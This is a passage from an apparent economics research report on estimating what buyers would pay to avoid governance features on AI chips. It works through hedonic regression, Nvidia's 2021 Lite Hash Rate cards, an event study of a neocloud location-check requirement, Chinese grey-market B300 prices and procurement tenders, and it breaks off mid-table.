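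A buyer who rejects governed chips in a survey may still buy some in practice. A cloud company that dislikes location reporting might accept it if a domestic auditor held the records, and a ministry might keep using governed chips for ordinary work while buying a few ungoverned ones for sensitive systems. A survey that offers only a governed chip, an ungoverned chip or neither would count both as lost customers. After the choice tasks, the researcher should therefore ask how much of the organisation's next order would change and what the supplier could do to keep the order.

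## Estimating a premium from restricted and unrestricted versions of a chip

Survey respondents don't have to spend money, whereas a market price gap comes from buyers who have. If two versions of a chip differ only in a governance feature and the version without it sells for 10 per cent more, some buyers must value its absence at 10 per cent or more of the governed version's price. No AI chip appears to sell openly in two such versions yet. The closest case is a set of graphics cards that Nvidia sold in 2021 with and without a limit on cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia's plan to require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence may provide new evidence.

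### When a price gap reveals willingness to pay

Suppose a governed chip costs $30,000 and an ungoverned one costs $33,000. Among buyers who could have had either, those who chose the ungoverned chip have a WTP of at least $3,000, and those who chose the governed chip have a WTP of at most $3,000. In a competitive market, the price gap settles at the marginal buyer's WTP. If 200 of every 1,000 chips sold are ungoverned, buyers with a WTP of $3,000 or more account for a fifth of purchases. To estimate the rest of the distribution, the analyst needs price gaps from times when ungoverned chips were scarcer or more plentiful.

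The gap has this meaning only if ungoverned chips are in limited supply. If dealers could get as many as they liked at the same cost as governed ones, competition would push the gap towards zero, even if some buyers would have paid double. A gap of zero can mean that nobody minds the feature, or that everyone who minds has found a chip without it. Buyers also need to know which version they are getting, and sellers must compete. A manufacturer that controls both versions can set the gap to suit its own strategy, so resale prices are usually better evidence than list prices.

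### Hedonic regression

Two chips on sale seldom match exactly. Hedonic regression deals with this by explaining each chip's price by its characteristics, so that the analyst can compare chips as if everything but the feature were equal. A suitable equation is

ln(price) = a + b₁ × performance + b₂ × memory + b₃ × age + b₄ × warranty + seller effect + date effect + g × governed + error

where ln is the natural logarithm, "governed" equals 1 for a chip with the feature and 0 for one without, and each seller and each week has its own effect. The coefficient g is the difference that remains after the other terms have done their work. If g is −0.08, an ungoverned chip costs e^0.08 − 1, or 8.3 per cent, more than a comparable governed one. With a standard error of 0.02, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 13 per cent. The standard error must allow for the fact that one seller's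 prices resemble each other.

Omitting a characteristic can hide the premium. Suppose a warranty adds about 10 per cent to a chip's price, and 80 per cent of governed chips and 20 per cent of ungoverned chips have one. Omitting the warranty term raises g by 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.06, so the estimated premium falls from about 8 per cent to about 2 per cent.

For rented chips, the seller affects the price even more. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientific research, lists on-demand H100 rates from September 2026 of about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds (neoclouds) and $7 to $11 at the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers). Nvidia's requirement covers neoclouds but not hyperscalers. An analyst who compared the two without controlling for the type of seller would find that "ungoverned" chips rent for about three times as much, but almost none of that difference would come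 from location checks.

A regression cannot isolate the effect of a governance feature if the feature always comes with something else. If every governed chip is new and every ungoverned one is three years old, for example, the analyst cannot tell buyers' aversion to the feature from the effect of age. Before running the regression, the analyst should check that both versions exist at similar ages and speeds and from similar sellers.

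### What else a gap can contain

A scarcity premium raises the price of both versions, and it cancels out of the price difference if buyers can get both equally quickly. It does not cancel out if governed chips have a nine-month waiting list and ungoverned ones are in stock. A cloud company that rents out an H100 at $2.74 an hour for 80 per cent of the time takes in about $14,400 in nine months, before costs. It might pay thousands of dollars extra for a chip that is available now, even if it does not care about the governance feature.

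Legal risk can widen or narrow the price gap between the two versions. A dealer who sees a 5 per cent chance that the authorities will seize a $30,000 chip needs $1,500 more to sell it, while a buyer who sees the same chance will offer $1,500 less. Both effects apply to the prices of B300 and A100 chips in China. Lost support also lowers the price of the ungoverned chip.

Expected resale value can also raise the premium, and is easier to overlook. A university that has no objection to location checks may still pay more for an ungoverned chip if it expects the next owner to object. If that owner will pay $2,000 extra in two years, the university can pay up to about $1,650 extra today, at a 10 per cent annual cost of capital. The university would then be paying a premium because of the next owner's expected aversion rather than its own.

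### The Lite Hash Rate cards of 2021

In 2021 people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by "mining", or running repetitive calculations on graphics cards. Miners bought so many cards that gamers could hardly find any, so Nvidia added a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut it to half speed. *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, by Nvidia's Wuebbling, announced that newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards would have the limiter from late May. Cards made earlier kept their full speed. Nvidia's partners had to mark the limited cards "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, on the box and in shop listings, so buyers of new cards could tell the versions apart.

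The limiter had little effect on tasks other than mining. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, had not seen it slow any other task on the RTX 3060, which had a limiter from launch. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021) covered a test in which a limited RTX 3060 made about 21 million mining calculations a second, while earlier cards started at 40 million before their limiter took effect. The test found no difference in gaming performance.

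TechSpot (2021) compared completed eBay sales of the two versions in August 2021. By then miners could get about 70 per cent of full speed from a limited card, so the limiter reduced their output by 30 per cent rather than half. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) gives the nearest figures for mining income, which were about $3.50 a day for an RTX 3060 Ti and over $5 for an RTX 3080 in mid-September 2021. TechSpot reported that mining had become about 25 per cent less profitable since August, so dividing these figures by 0.75 gives rough August values.

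| | RTX 3060 Ti | RTX 3080 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited version | About $850 | $1,400–1,500 |
| Unlimited version | $1,250 or more | $1,800 or more |
| Gap | About $400 (47%) | About $300–400 (20–29%) |
| Estimated mining income per day at full speed | $4.67 | $6.67 |
| Income lost per day to the limiter | $1.40 | $2.00 |
| Days of lost income that equal the gap | 286 | 150–200 |

The calculation assumes that the September income was for unlimited cards, but Tom's Hardware did not separate the two versions. If the figure was for limited cards running at 70 per cent speed, an RTX 3060 Ti would lose $2.00 a day and the price gap would equal 200 days of lost income.

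Whether $400 was a sensible premium depends on how long the miner expected to mine. Ethereum's developers planned to replace mining with another system, and in August Tom's Hardware expected the change within a few months unless they delayed it. Over 120 days, the lost income on an RTX 3060 Ti would have been $168. The change actually came in September 2022, and at a constant $1.40 a day the loss until then would have been about $540. A miner could also hope to recover part of the $400 by selling the card to another miner. The premium lies between the two loss estimates, so it is about as large as lost income would lead one to expect, but those estimates differ by a factor of three even though anyone could look up what a card earned.

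Comparing the resale prices of the two versions removed much of the shortage's effect. The RTX 3060 Ti had a list price of $400, and even the limited version sold for more than twice that. An analyst who compared an unlimited card's resale price with its list price would have put the premium at over 200 per cent. List prices alone would have shown no premium, because TechSpot gives a single list price for both versions.

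We can also use the average prices to roughly estimate the share of buyers who paid the premium. TechSpot put the average eBay price of all RTX 3060 Ti cards at about $950. If limited cards sold for $850 and unlimited ones for $1,250, a quarter of the cards sold must have been unlimited, since 0.75 × $850 + 0.25 × $1,250 = $950. The same calculation for the RTX 3080 gives a share of roughly half. The percentage premium was therefore higher for the model whose unlimited version was scarcer. This is what we would expect if the price depends on the marginal buyer, but two models are too few to rule out other explanations.

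The gap seems to have narrowed afterwards.

| Date | Source | Price difference between versions |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | TechSpot | 47% on the RTX 3060 Ti, 20–29% on the RTX 3080 |
| October 2021 | TechSpot | Limited cards "slightly" cheaper at times |
| November 2021 | Tom's Hardware | Unlimited cards about 10–20% dearer |
| Apparently early 2022 | A forum user | $100 (about 12%) on the RTX 3060 Ti, none on the RTX 3080 |

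The forum user legcramp suggested that buyers of the RTX 3080 no longer had time to earn back their money before mining ended. The limiter was also becoming less effective. It was later defeated, and the price gap should shrink towards nothing once both versions mine at the same speed. According to WhatToMine, a site that tracks mining income, Nvidia eventually removed the limiter in a driver update. Since mining income and the limiter's effect both changed over these months, the figures cannot show how much each narrowed the gap.

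The later figures are also rough. Tom's Hardware stopped trying to separate the versions in October because many eBay listings did not specify the version. Mislabelling versions makes the price gap between them look smaller. If the two versions are equally common and an analyst mislabels a fifth of each, a true gap of 20 per cent will appear as 12 per cent. For AI chips, an analyst should use only listings that identify the version, or buy a few chips and check.

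### Why the motive was unusually clear

A gamer lost nothing by buying a limited card, so anyone who paid $400 more for an unlimited one was almost certainly a miner or hoped to sell to one. The limiter was certain to block part of the miner's use, so in the sum of motives set out earlier, W = pL + C + S + B, p was 1 and L was the lost mining income. The limiter sent no records to anyone, so C, the cost of disclosure, was zero. It gave no foreign government a way to switch a card off, and it added little work for the owner. Mining was legal, so paying to avoid the limiter was not evasion as defined here, but the miner's position resembled an evader's because the limiter existed to obstruct mining.

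The result would have been much harder to interpret if the limiter had also sent Nvidia a log of each card's activity. Some gamers and many businesses would then have paid extra for privacy, and their purchases would have looked the same as the miners'. Location verification and usage metering raise the same problem because they give several kinds of buyer a reason to pay more for chips without them.

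The premium also reflected what a particular group of buyers would pay. Tom's Hardware thought that most eBay sales in November 2021 were still going to miners. Most gamers would have paid nothing to avoid a limiter, so a forecast that graphics-card buyers in general would pay 47 per cent more would have been badly wrong. A regulator could make the same mistake with a premium from a grey market in AI chips.

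### An event study of the Fleet Intelligence requirement

An event study compares prices before and after a rule, and sets the change against the change for a similar group that the rule does not affect. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026 suits this design because it treats neoclouds differently according to nationality. The analyst can estimate

ln(rent) = provider-and-chip effect + chip-and-week effect + g × (affected × after) + error

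where "affected" equals 1 for a neocloud that must use the tool and "after" equals 1 once the rule applies. The provider-and-chip effect allows for one company always charging more than another for the same chip, and the chip-and-week effect for movements in the whole market. If the rent of a B200 falls from $5.00 to $4.90 at affected neoclouds (2 per cent) and rises from $5.20 to $5.25 at unaffected ones (1 per cent), g is about −0.03.

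That 3 per cent would be the effect on what tenants pay, not the neoclouds' own WTP for ungoverned chips. A neocloud's aversion would affect its hardware orders and the resale prices of chips it could buy without the tool. Rents also fall if tenants dislike the checks, but rise if neoclouds respond by buying fewer chips. If tenants move from affected to unaffected providers, rents rise in the comparison group, so the measured difference is larger than the fall at the affected companies.

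#### Providers and price data

Companies likely to be affected include Nebius in the Netherlands, Verda in Finland and Hyperstack in Britain. Lambda, Crusoe, Runpod and CoreWeave are American, so they make a natural comparison group. Scaleway in France and Civo in Britain also sell ordinary cloud services, so Nvidia might not count them as neoclouds. Nebius has data centres in both the United States and Europe, and it is unclear whether the rule will depend on where the company is based or where the data centre is. Nvidia has not published a list of affected companies, so the analyst should fix the groups in advance and change them only if Nvidia publishes one.

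The analyst may also be able to compare chip generations at the same provider. According to Voltgrid News, the signed self-reporting behind Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If the requirement covers only those generations, it would affect a B200 at Nebius but not an older H100 there. The analyst could then check whether the B200's rent changes more relative to the H100's at Nebius than at Lambda. This would remove the effect of anything that changes all of Nebius's rents equally, such as a local rise in electricity prices. Nvidia has not said which generations the requirement will cover.

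Several companies track chip rental prices. Silicon Data publishes daily indices for the H100, H200, A100, B200 and B300, with separate neocloud and hyperscaler series for the H100 and A100. A neocloud index that mixes American and foreign companies isn't enough for this comparison, but Silicon Data also sells prices by country. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists rates by provider, including Scaleway, Verda, Civo, Lambda and Runpod, and offers a file of past prices. Its data need cleaning, since the H100 price at the top of its page is 16 cents an hour, presumably a mistake or the price of renting part of a chip.

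Advertised prices are a weak substitute for what tenants pay. The H100's median advertised price in mid-October was 29 per cent above the transaction index, and it came from only 36 listings by 34 providers, as EconoTimes noted. Large tenants also negotiate contracts that can last for years, so their rents may not change for a long time. The analyst should use transaction prices for new contracts where possible, and always use the same index for the "before" and "after" periods.

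#### Earlier trends and anticipation

The comparison is only fair if the two groups' rents were moving together before news of the rule. To test this, the analyst replaces the single "after" term with one for each week, measured against a week before the news. The estimates for the other weeks before the news should be close to zero. If foreign neoclouds' rents were already falling by half a per cent a week relative to American ones, a further fall in December would be little evidence that the rule had an effect. As a second test, the analyst can pretend that the rule arrived on 1 September and check that the estimated effect is close to zero.

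Nvidia has not given a start date, which complicates the estimate. Tenants and neoclouds may react to the announcement, to the start of enforcement, or to earlier rumours. A neocloud that expects the rule to cover only new purchases might order chips early, and a tenant might sign a long lease before the checks begin. The analyst should therefore estimate separate effects for the announcement and for enforcement, and exclude the final weeks before 30 November from the baseline. Nvidia has also not settled details such as the penalty for refusing and whether it will share data with BIS outside audits, and each of these could cause another reaction.

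#### Other rules in late 2026

The biggest difficulty is that many other things changed at the same time. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), BIS announced a rule on remote access on 16 November that took effect three days later. Overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China now need an American licence, and those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. If Chinese tenants leave foreign neoclouds as a result, rents there will fall, and an analyst could mistakenly attribute the drop to location checks.

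Faisal also relays a report that Nvidia now makes neoclouds list their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips. This raises a separate privacy concern. The requirement seems to apply to American neoclouds too, so the comparison would remove its effect if tenants everywhere minded equally. But a French tenant may mind an American company having its name more than an American tenant does.

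The new rules also require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as Martin reports. Leaving out providers in those countries and comparing European neoclouds with American ones would remove much of this problem, but not all of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that Nvidia's announcement of the Fleet Intelligence requirement also committed the company to applying the remote-access rules worldwide, so their effects cannot be separated by date. Nvidia's chief executive had also left and returned to the post earlier in November, which unsettled customers.

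The tool may bring benefits that offset the aversion. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American hardware supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its Malaysian customers get approval for chips. An event study would measure only the combined effect of the aversion and the easier access to chips.

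#### Data so far and the size of effect to expect

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of affected and unaffected providers. Such a comparison will be noisy. In the last readings before the announcement, for the week to 28 November, the B200's hourly rent rose 4.7 per cent to $9.52, while the implied rent of the similar B300 fell 5.7 per cent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes. On 3 December, after the announcement, 24 of the 82 listings in the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* were at least 20 per cent below their own 90-day median. That index mixes many kinds of chip and provider, so the falls do not show whether Fleet Intelligence affected prices.

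The effect could easily be smaller than the noise. In the earlier example, a WTP of 10 per cent of an H100's purchase price came to only about 4 per cent of its rent. Suppose the analyst has eight affected and eight unaffected providers, whose rents vary by 5 per cent around the market trend. Rents change slowly, so 12 weeks of data might contain only as much information as two independent weeks. With 12 weeks on each side of the rule, the standard error would be

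5 × √[(1/8 + 1/8) × (1/2 + 1/2)] = 2.5 percentage points

and the confidence interval would extend about 5 points either way. An effect of 4 per cent would not be distinguishable from zero. More providers would help, but there are not many large neoclouds to add.

### What take-up of the voluntary version can show

The only public evidence of how owners behaved when they had a choice is that Fleet Intelligence covered 100,000 GPUs by November. Nvidia has not said how many GPUs could have used it. Take-up would be 10 per cent if the number was 1 million, but only 1 per cent if it was 10 million. Nvidia also has not said how many owners are involved, and a handful of large companies could account for most of the total.

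Many owners probably installed the tool for its monitoring, which TechSpot says covers hardware health and energy use. An owner will install it if the monitoring is worth more than the trouble and the loss of privacy. If comparable monitoring from another company cost $30 per GPU a year (an invented figure), it would cost $120 over four years, or 0.4 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip. An owner who chose Fleet Intelligence to save that money would pay less than $120 to avoid its location reporting. Take-up can therefore give quite a tight upper limit on the premium that adopters would pay.

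Take-up sets no such limit for other owners, who may object strongly, already have good monitoring software, or not have heard of the tool. Take-up figures by country and type of owner would be more useful, especially if Nvidia also released the share of users who removed the tool after the company's November announcement. American neoclouds can still choose whether to use the tool, so their take-up in 2027 will remain informative after foreign neoclouds' take-up no longer is.

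### How well paired prices separate motives

An analyst cannot use a single price gap to distinguish buyers' motives unless, as in 2021, only one kind of buyer has any reason to pay. Measuring the gap in a lawful market does not solve this problem. If smugglers buy ungoverned chips in Germany, they raise the premium there for everyone, so the German price will reflect what the chips are worth to smugglers even if most German buyers are honest.

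Changes in the gap over time offer a little more evidence. A gap that rises and falls with the profit from illegal resale suggests evasion, much as TechSpot saw graphics-card prices follow mining income for most of 2021. But in October of that year, TechSpot found that prices of Nvidia's latest cards fell slightly even though mining had become 25 to 30 per cent more profitable. Such evidence would be weaker still for AI chips, because diplomatic quarrels that make buyers worry about American control often also lead to tighter export rules, which make smuggling more profitable.

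The Fleet Intelligence study would detect some motives better than others because of who is in each group. Tenants worried about American control would have little reason to avoid a location check by leaving Verda for Lambda, an American company. They are more likely to buy their own hardware or choose another manufacturer's chips, which would not raise rents at Lambda. Location checks also do not identify who is renting a chip, so they pose little threat to a tenant breaking the rules from abroad. The checks instead threaten neocloud owners who move or resell chips illegally, whose losses would appear in hardware orders rather than rents. A fall in rents at foreign neoclouds, after allowing for the remote-access rules, would therefore be better evidence of privacy concerns than of evasion or sovereignty concerns.

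## What grey-market chip prices in China reveal

The widest price gaps for AI chips are in China, because the United States bans sales of the best ones there and dealers resell smuggled stock. In November 2026, some dealers asked five to six times the American price for a server containing eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. That gap doesn't measure what buyers would pay to avoid governance features, because neither the smuggled servers nor those sold in the United States have compulsory governance features.

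### A price series for B300 servers

Most of the available figures come from anonymous traders, and few are known to be prices that someone paid. In April 2026 a Reuters report in The Standard, citing industry sources, put the price of a server at about 7 million yuan, up from about 4 million in late 2025. In June the Financial Times interviewed several traders and reported a price above 8 million, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), collected dealers' quotes in Shenzhen up to October. An industry insider also sent the magazine a purchase contract, the only documentary evidence among these sources.

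The later figures are weaker evidence. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives $2.8 million for a "rack", presumably the same eight-chip server. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives asking prices of up to $3.4 million. An investor's column, *东南亚断货，国内英伟达B300现货价格暴涨三倍* (美股投资客, 2026), mentions an offer at 23 million yuan. On 3 December, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report of $3 million quotes, but a Shenzhen reseller said the servers had long been out of stock.

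News reports convert yuan to dollars at different rates. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* converts 4 million yuan to $589,000, or about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* values 600,000 yuan at both $82,000 and $67,000. The table uses 6.8 yuan to the dollar throughout. Its American prices, $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 afterwards, come from Reuters.

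| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of US price | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4m yuan | $0.59m | 1.2 | Traders' estimate | The Standard |
| April 2026 | About 7m yuan | $1.03m | 1.9 | Traders' estimate | The Standard |
| June | Over 8m yuan | $1.18m | 2.1 | Traders' estimate | OODA Loop |
| 8 September | 10.3m yuan | $1.51m | 2.8 | Contract, delivery in 4–8 weeks | Caijing |
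| September | Over 15m yuan | $2.21m | 4.0 | Quote, in stock | Caijing |
| 10 October | Over 17m yuan | $2.50m | 4.5 | Quote, in stock | Caijing |
| 9 November | 19m yuan | $2.8m | 5.1 | Sale or quote, unclear | Downing |
| 19 November | 23m yuan | $3.38m | 6.1 | Unverified offer | 美股投资客 |
| 26 November | Up to 23m yuan | $3.4m | 6.2 | Quote | Ferreira |
| 3 December | 20m yuan | $3.0m | 5.5 | Quote, out of stock | 方 |

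The American price is uncertain too. The Financial Times put it at about $400,000, which would raise the June multiple from 2.1 to 2.9.

Rents are a reason to doubt the November quotes. The investor's column puts the monthly rent of a B300 server in China at 400,000 yuan, or about $10 per chip-hour. 方 gives an American rent of $7.19, while EconoTimes reported $10.85 for late November. Chinese rents were therefore between 7 per cent below and 40 per cent above American ones, while dealers in China were asking five or six times the American price for the server itself. At that rent, a buyer who paid 23 million yuan would need nearly five years to recover the price, before paying for electricity. An American buyer would need about 13 months at $7.19 an hour. Buyers in China may expect rents to climb or have strong reasons to own their machines, but it may also be that few pay the quoted price.

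### Why the gap is not an avoidance premium

Fleet Intelligence works through a program that the owner installs. Nvidia lists the B300's Blackwell generation as supported, but that does not make a B300 governed, because owners in both the United States and Shenzhen could leave the program out. Nvidia announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds on 30 November, after every price in the table except the last.

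The price gap also predates Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. Two and a half years before Nvidia announced the tool, The Japan Times (2023) found two vendors in Shenzhen offering Nvidia's A100 chip for $20,000, double the usual price. By 2024 the gap had reversed for rentals. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times finding that a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States. In mid-2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*, racks of the newer B200 sold in China for 50 per cent more than in the United States.

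Changes in supply explain these gaps better than aversion to governance features does. If the gaps measured aversion, Chinese buyers would have disliked the features in 2023, welcomed them in 2024 and disliked them again in 2025. Tom's Hardware attributes the earlier discount on rental prices to plentiful smuggled chips.

Some buyers may pay extra now because they fear that Nvidia will add a lock to later chips or firmware. This could raise grey-market prices a little, but no one could tell from the prices how much.

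### Dividing the gap

Caijing's September figures allow a rough breakdown of the $1.66 million gap between the spot price and the American price. A server in stock cost over 15 million yuan, while one promised under the contract in four to eight weeks cost 10.3 million, including tax. If the tax was the 13 per cent that China charges on ordinary imports, the gap splits as follows.

| Part of the September gap | Approximate amount |
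|---|---|
| Spot price above the contract price | $690,000 |
| Tax included in the contract price | $170,000 |
| Contract price before tax, above the American price | $790,000 |

(The parts do not quite add up to the total because of rounding.)

The $690,000 is what buyers paid to have the server at once and to avoid the risk that it would never arrive. In one of the magazine's examples, a seller has agreed to deliver a server for 7 million yuan, but by the time it arrives the spot price is 13 million. The seller can break the contract, pay a 30 per cent penalty of 2.1 million and still make 3.9 million more by selling to someone else. Fraud is also common, and courts may not enforce a contract for smuggled goods. If fear of fraud alone explained the September discount, and buyers expected the spot price to stay the same, a buyer paying in advance would have to see a 31 per cent chance of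 losing everything (1 − 10.3 ÷ 15). Impatience presumably accounts for some of the discount, but the data don't show how much.

The $790,000 reflects scarcity, middlemen's profits and legal risk, minus whatever buyers deduct for lost support. Counting scarcity and profits separately would count the same money twice, because the shortage determines what buyers will pay and middlemen keep whatever is left after their costs. Small brokers keep very little. One whom Caijing followed hoped for a fee of about $5,000 a server, or 0.2 per cent of the spot price, and had not completed a deal in two months. The magazine found that the large profits went to companies outside China that control supply, but it gives no figure for them.

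Legal risk is hard to size because a prosecuted dealer loses more than the server. A dealer who pays $550,000 for a server and receives $1.34 million before tax could have 59 per cent of the servers seized and still break even, ignoring other costs. Actual seizures are probably much rarer than that, so much of the $790,000 difference must be profit or compensation for the threat of prison. Traders told the Financial Times that the business was becoming riskier, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. Legal risk to buyers pushes the price down. Many Chinese technology companies avoid putting Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of American sanctions, according to The Standard.

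Nvidia does not service smuggled systems, which also lowers their price. Independent firms provide some of the missing support. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reported that about a dozen companies repaired advanced Nvidia chips, mostly H100s. Their repair fees and the cost of server downtime would help to estimate how much the loss of Nvidia's support lowers the price.

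Prices in late 2025 limit how much avoiding governance features could have added to the market price in China. A server there cost about $88,000 (18 per cent) more than in the United States. If the Chinese price included 13 per cent tax, only about $21,000 (4 per cent) remained for everything else. The price could have included a 30 per cent avoidance premium only if buyers had also deducted a lot for lost support. A few buyers might still have been willing to pay much more than the market price. By October the gap had grown to about $1.95 million, although the chip had not changed.

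### A difference-in-differences example

An analyst might try to avoid these problems by applying difference-in-differences, the method used in the event study of neocloud rents, to two chips inside China, so that influences common to both cancel out. The A100 looks like a good comparison because Fleet Intelligence doesn't support it, and prices from late 2025 and June 2026 fall before and after the tool's general release. Tom's Hardware repeats the Financial Times figures for both servers.

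| | Late 2025 | June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server (not supported) | 200,000 yuan | Up to 600,000 yuan | 3 |
| B300 server (supported) | 4 million yuan | Over 8 million yuan | 2 |

The relative price of the A100 server rose by

3 ÷ 2 − 1 = 50 per cent

The B300 did not become a governed chip during those months, so we cannot conclude that buyers came to value older hardware 50 per cent more because it could not report on them. That conclusion would be unreliable even if the tool had been compulsory.

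Comparing the B300's price rise with the A100's works only if both prices would have risen by the same proportion without the feature. There is no reason to expect that, because buyers turn to older servers when the best ones become scarce or too expensive. 方 reports that Shenzhen buyers who could not get B300s were settling for H200s, H100s and A100s. The B300 shortage therefore raised the A100's price too, so the A100 was not an independent baseline. Chinese customs removed another alternative by blocking the H200, which Washington had approved for export. The price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a much cheaper workstation card of the same generation as the B300, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026, which suggests that demand was spilling over into cheaper products generally.

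The answer also depends on whether the analyst measures price increases in percentages or in yuan. The A100 server's price rose by 400,000 yuan and the B300 server's by 4 million. In yuan, the supported B300 server gained 3.6 million more than the unsupported A100 server, so the supposed premium for avoiding the feature becomes a large discount. Percentages are usually better for comparing goods with such different prices.

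The price data is also weak evidence, because "up to 600,000" is the top of a range and "over 8 million" is a minimum. If a typical A100 server cost 400,000 yuan in June, both prices doubled and the premium is zero.

Adding the H100 would improve the test, because it is older and cheaper than the B300 but Fleet Intelligence supports it. If H100 prices had also tripled, demand for cheaper hardware would be the likely explanation. If they had only doubled, the feature's effect would be worth investigating further, although the H100 also differs from the A100 in speed and memory.

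### Ability to pay and the effect of enforcement

The grey-market prices show that some Chinese buyers who cannot get enough chips legally can pay several times the American price. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, reported small legal shipments under tight controls in September. The highest quotes are a poor guide to Chinese demand in general, since buyers who can't afford them rent chips, choose older ones or switch to Chinese ones. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites.

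Prices also respond to enforcement. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose by 75 per cent in China and 10 per cent in the United States. Reuters' sources linked the increase to the American crackdown, including the March prosecution of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. But demand also grew, so enforcement can't explain the whole increase. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the text processed by AI worldwide rose from 5 per cent in March 2025 to 32 per cent a year later.

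The American rule on remote access, which changed who could use the chips, gives a somewhat cleaner comparison because it took effect within days. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 per cent from mid-November to early December, while American rents for the same chip fell by 7 per cent from their October level. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s intended for data centres that served Chinese customers.

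These prices also help to estimate the evasion motive, which the earlier formula expressed as pL, the added probability of detection times the loss if detected. Suppose a location check raises a smuggler's chance of losing a server by 10 percentage points. Ignoring fines and selling costs, the loss is the server's price in China. In late 2025 that was $590,000, so the smuggler would have paid up to $59,000 to avoid the check, or 12 per cent of the American price. At October's quote of $2.5 million, the amount is $250,000, or 45 per cent. Enforcement that makes smuggled chips scarcer therefore makes it more profitable to defeat a location check, and an estimate of smugglers' WTP made before a crackdown would be too low afterwards.

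### Data that would measure avoidance

Estimating what buyers would pay to avoid a governance feature requires prices for the same chip with and without the feature, in the same market and the same week. Each record should show the price paid, delivery date, warranty, tax and condition. A hedonic regression could adjust for small differences in these, but it could not make up for missing prices if only one version is sold. Chinese procurement records of orders for banned chips have the same limitation as long as no governance feature is compulsory.

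If the price differences within matched pairs had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 35 pairs would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 points either way for the average difference. That is a small number of sales for a marketplace that handles thousands of B300s.

To compare prices with and without the feature, the feature would also have to stay with the chip when its owner sells it. Under the requirement that Martin describes, a B300 is governed while a foreign neocloud owns it but may not be after a university buys it. Both buyers would bid for the same machine, so it would have only one market price. If some B300s had a location check built into their firmware and others did not, there would be two prices to compare. Even then, prices in Shenzhen would mostly reflect the evasion motive.

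## Valuing requirements in procurement tenders

Grey-market prices show what dealers asked for a chip, but not which features buyers wanted. Public bodies usually have to state their requirements in writing, through a tender in which they invite suppliers to bid and award the contract under rules fixed in advance. If the rules give extra points to hardware that no foreign party can disable, they imply the most the buyer would pay for that feature. The buyer is also about to spend real money, unlike respondents in surveys of a sovereignty premium.

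### What a tender records

The buyer rejects any bid that fails a mandatory requirement, however cheap it is. It gives the other bids points on award criteria such as price, speed and delivery. After the deadline, the tender's records also include the bids and the award, which names the winner and sometimes the price.

These records are seldom in one place. The European Union publishes notices of its larger public contracts in Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), but a notice can be very short. The European Commission's *Dynamic Purchasing System for Cloud Services (CLOUD III DPS)* (2024) announced a system for buying cloud services worth an estimated €550 million. The notice names quality and price as the award criteria but gives no weights, and it refers readers to documents on another website. Under such a system, suppliers apply for admission and then compete for individual contracts. A researcher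 who collected only the opening notices could miss those later competitions.

Award notices can give just as little information. In one from TED (2020), the Commission recorded a single bid for an earlier cloud contract, so there was no losing bid to compare with the winner.

### Collecting and coding the clauses

The researcher should choose the buyers, dates and product categories before reading any clauses. EU notices carry standard product codes, such as 30211100 for supercomputers and 48820000 for servers. The search should also include 72000000, the general code for IT services, because the Commission used it for cloud computing. For each tender, the researcher needs the technical specification, the scoring rules and the buyer's answers to bidders' questions. The researcher should download these while the tender is open, in case the buyer takes them down.

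A keyword search for terms such as "telemetry", "remote access", "foreign control" and "disable", in the language of each tender, will find possible clauses, but someone has to read them. For example, NVIDIA (2026) sets out Nvidia's requirements for cloud companies that rent GPU capacity to it. These include telemetry, and metering accurate to within 0.1 per cent a month for dedicated capacity. The telemetry goes to the tenant, Nvidia, and shows whether the service is working. A keyword search would count these clauses as demands for governance features, although they give no outside party a way to check or limit the tenant.

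A coding sheet can prevent most such mistakes.

| Question | Possible codes |
|---|---|
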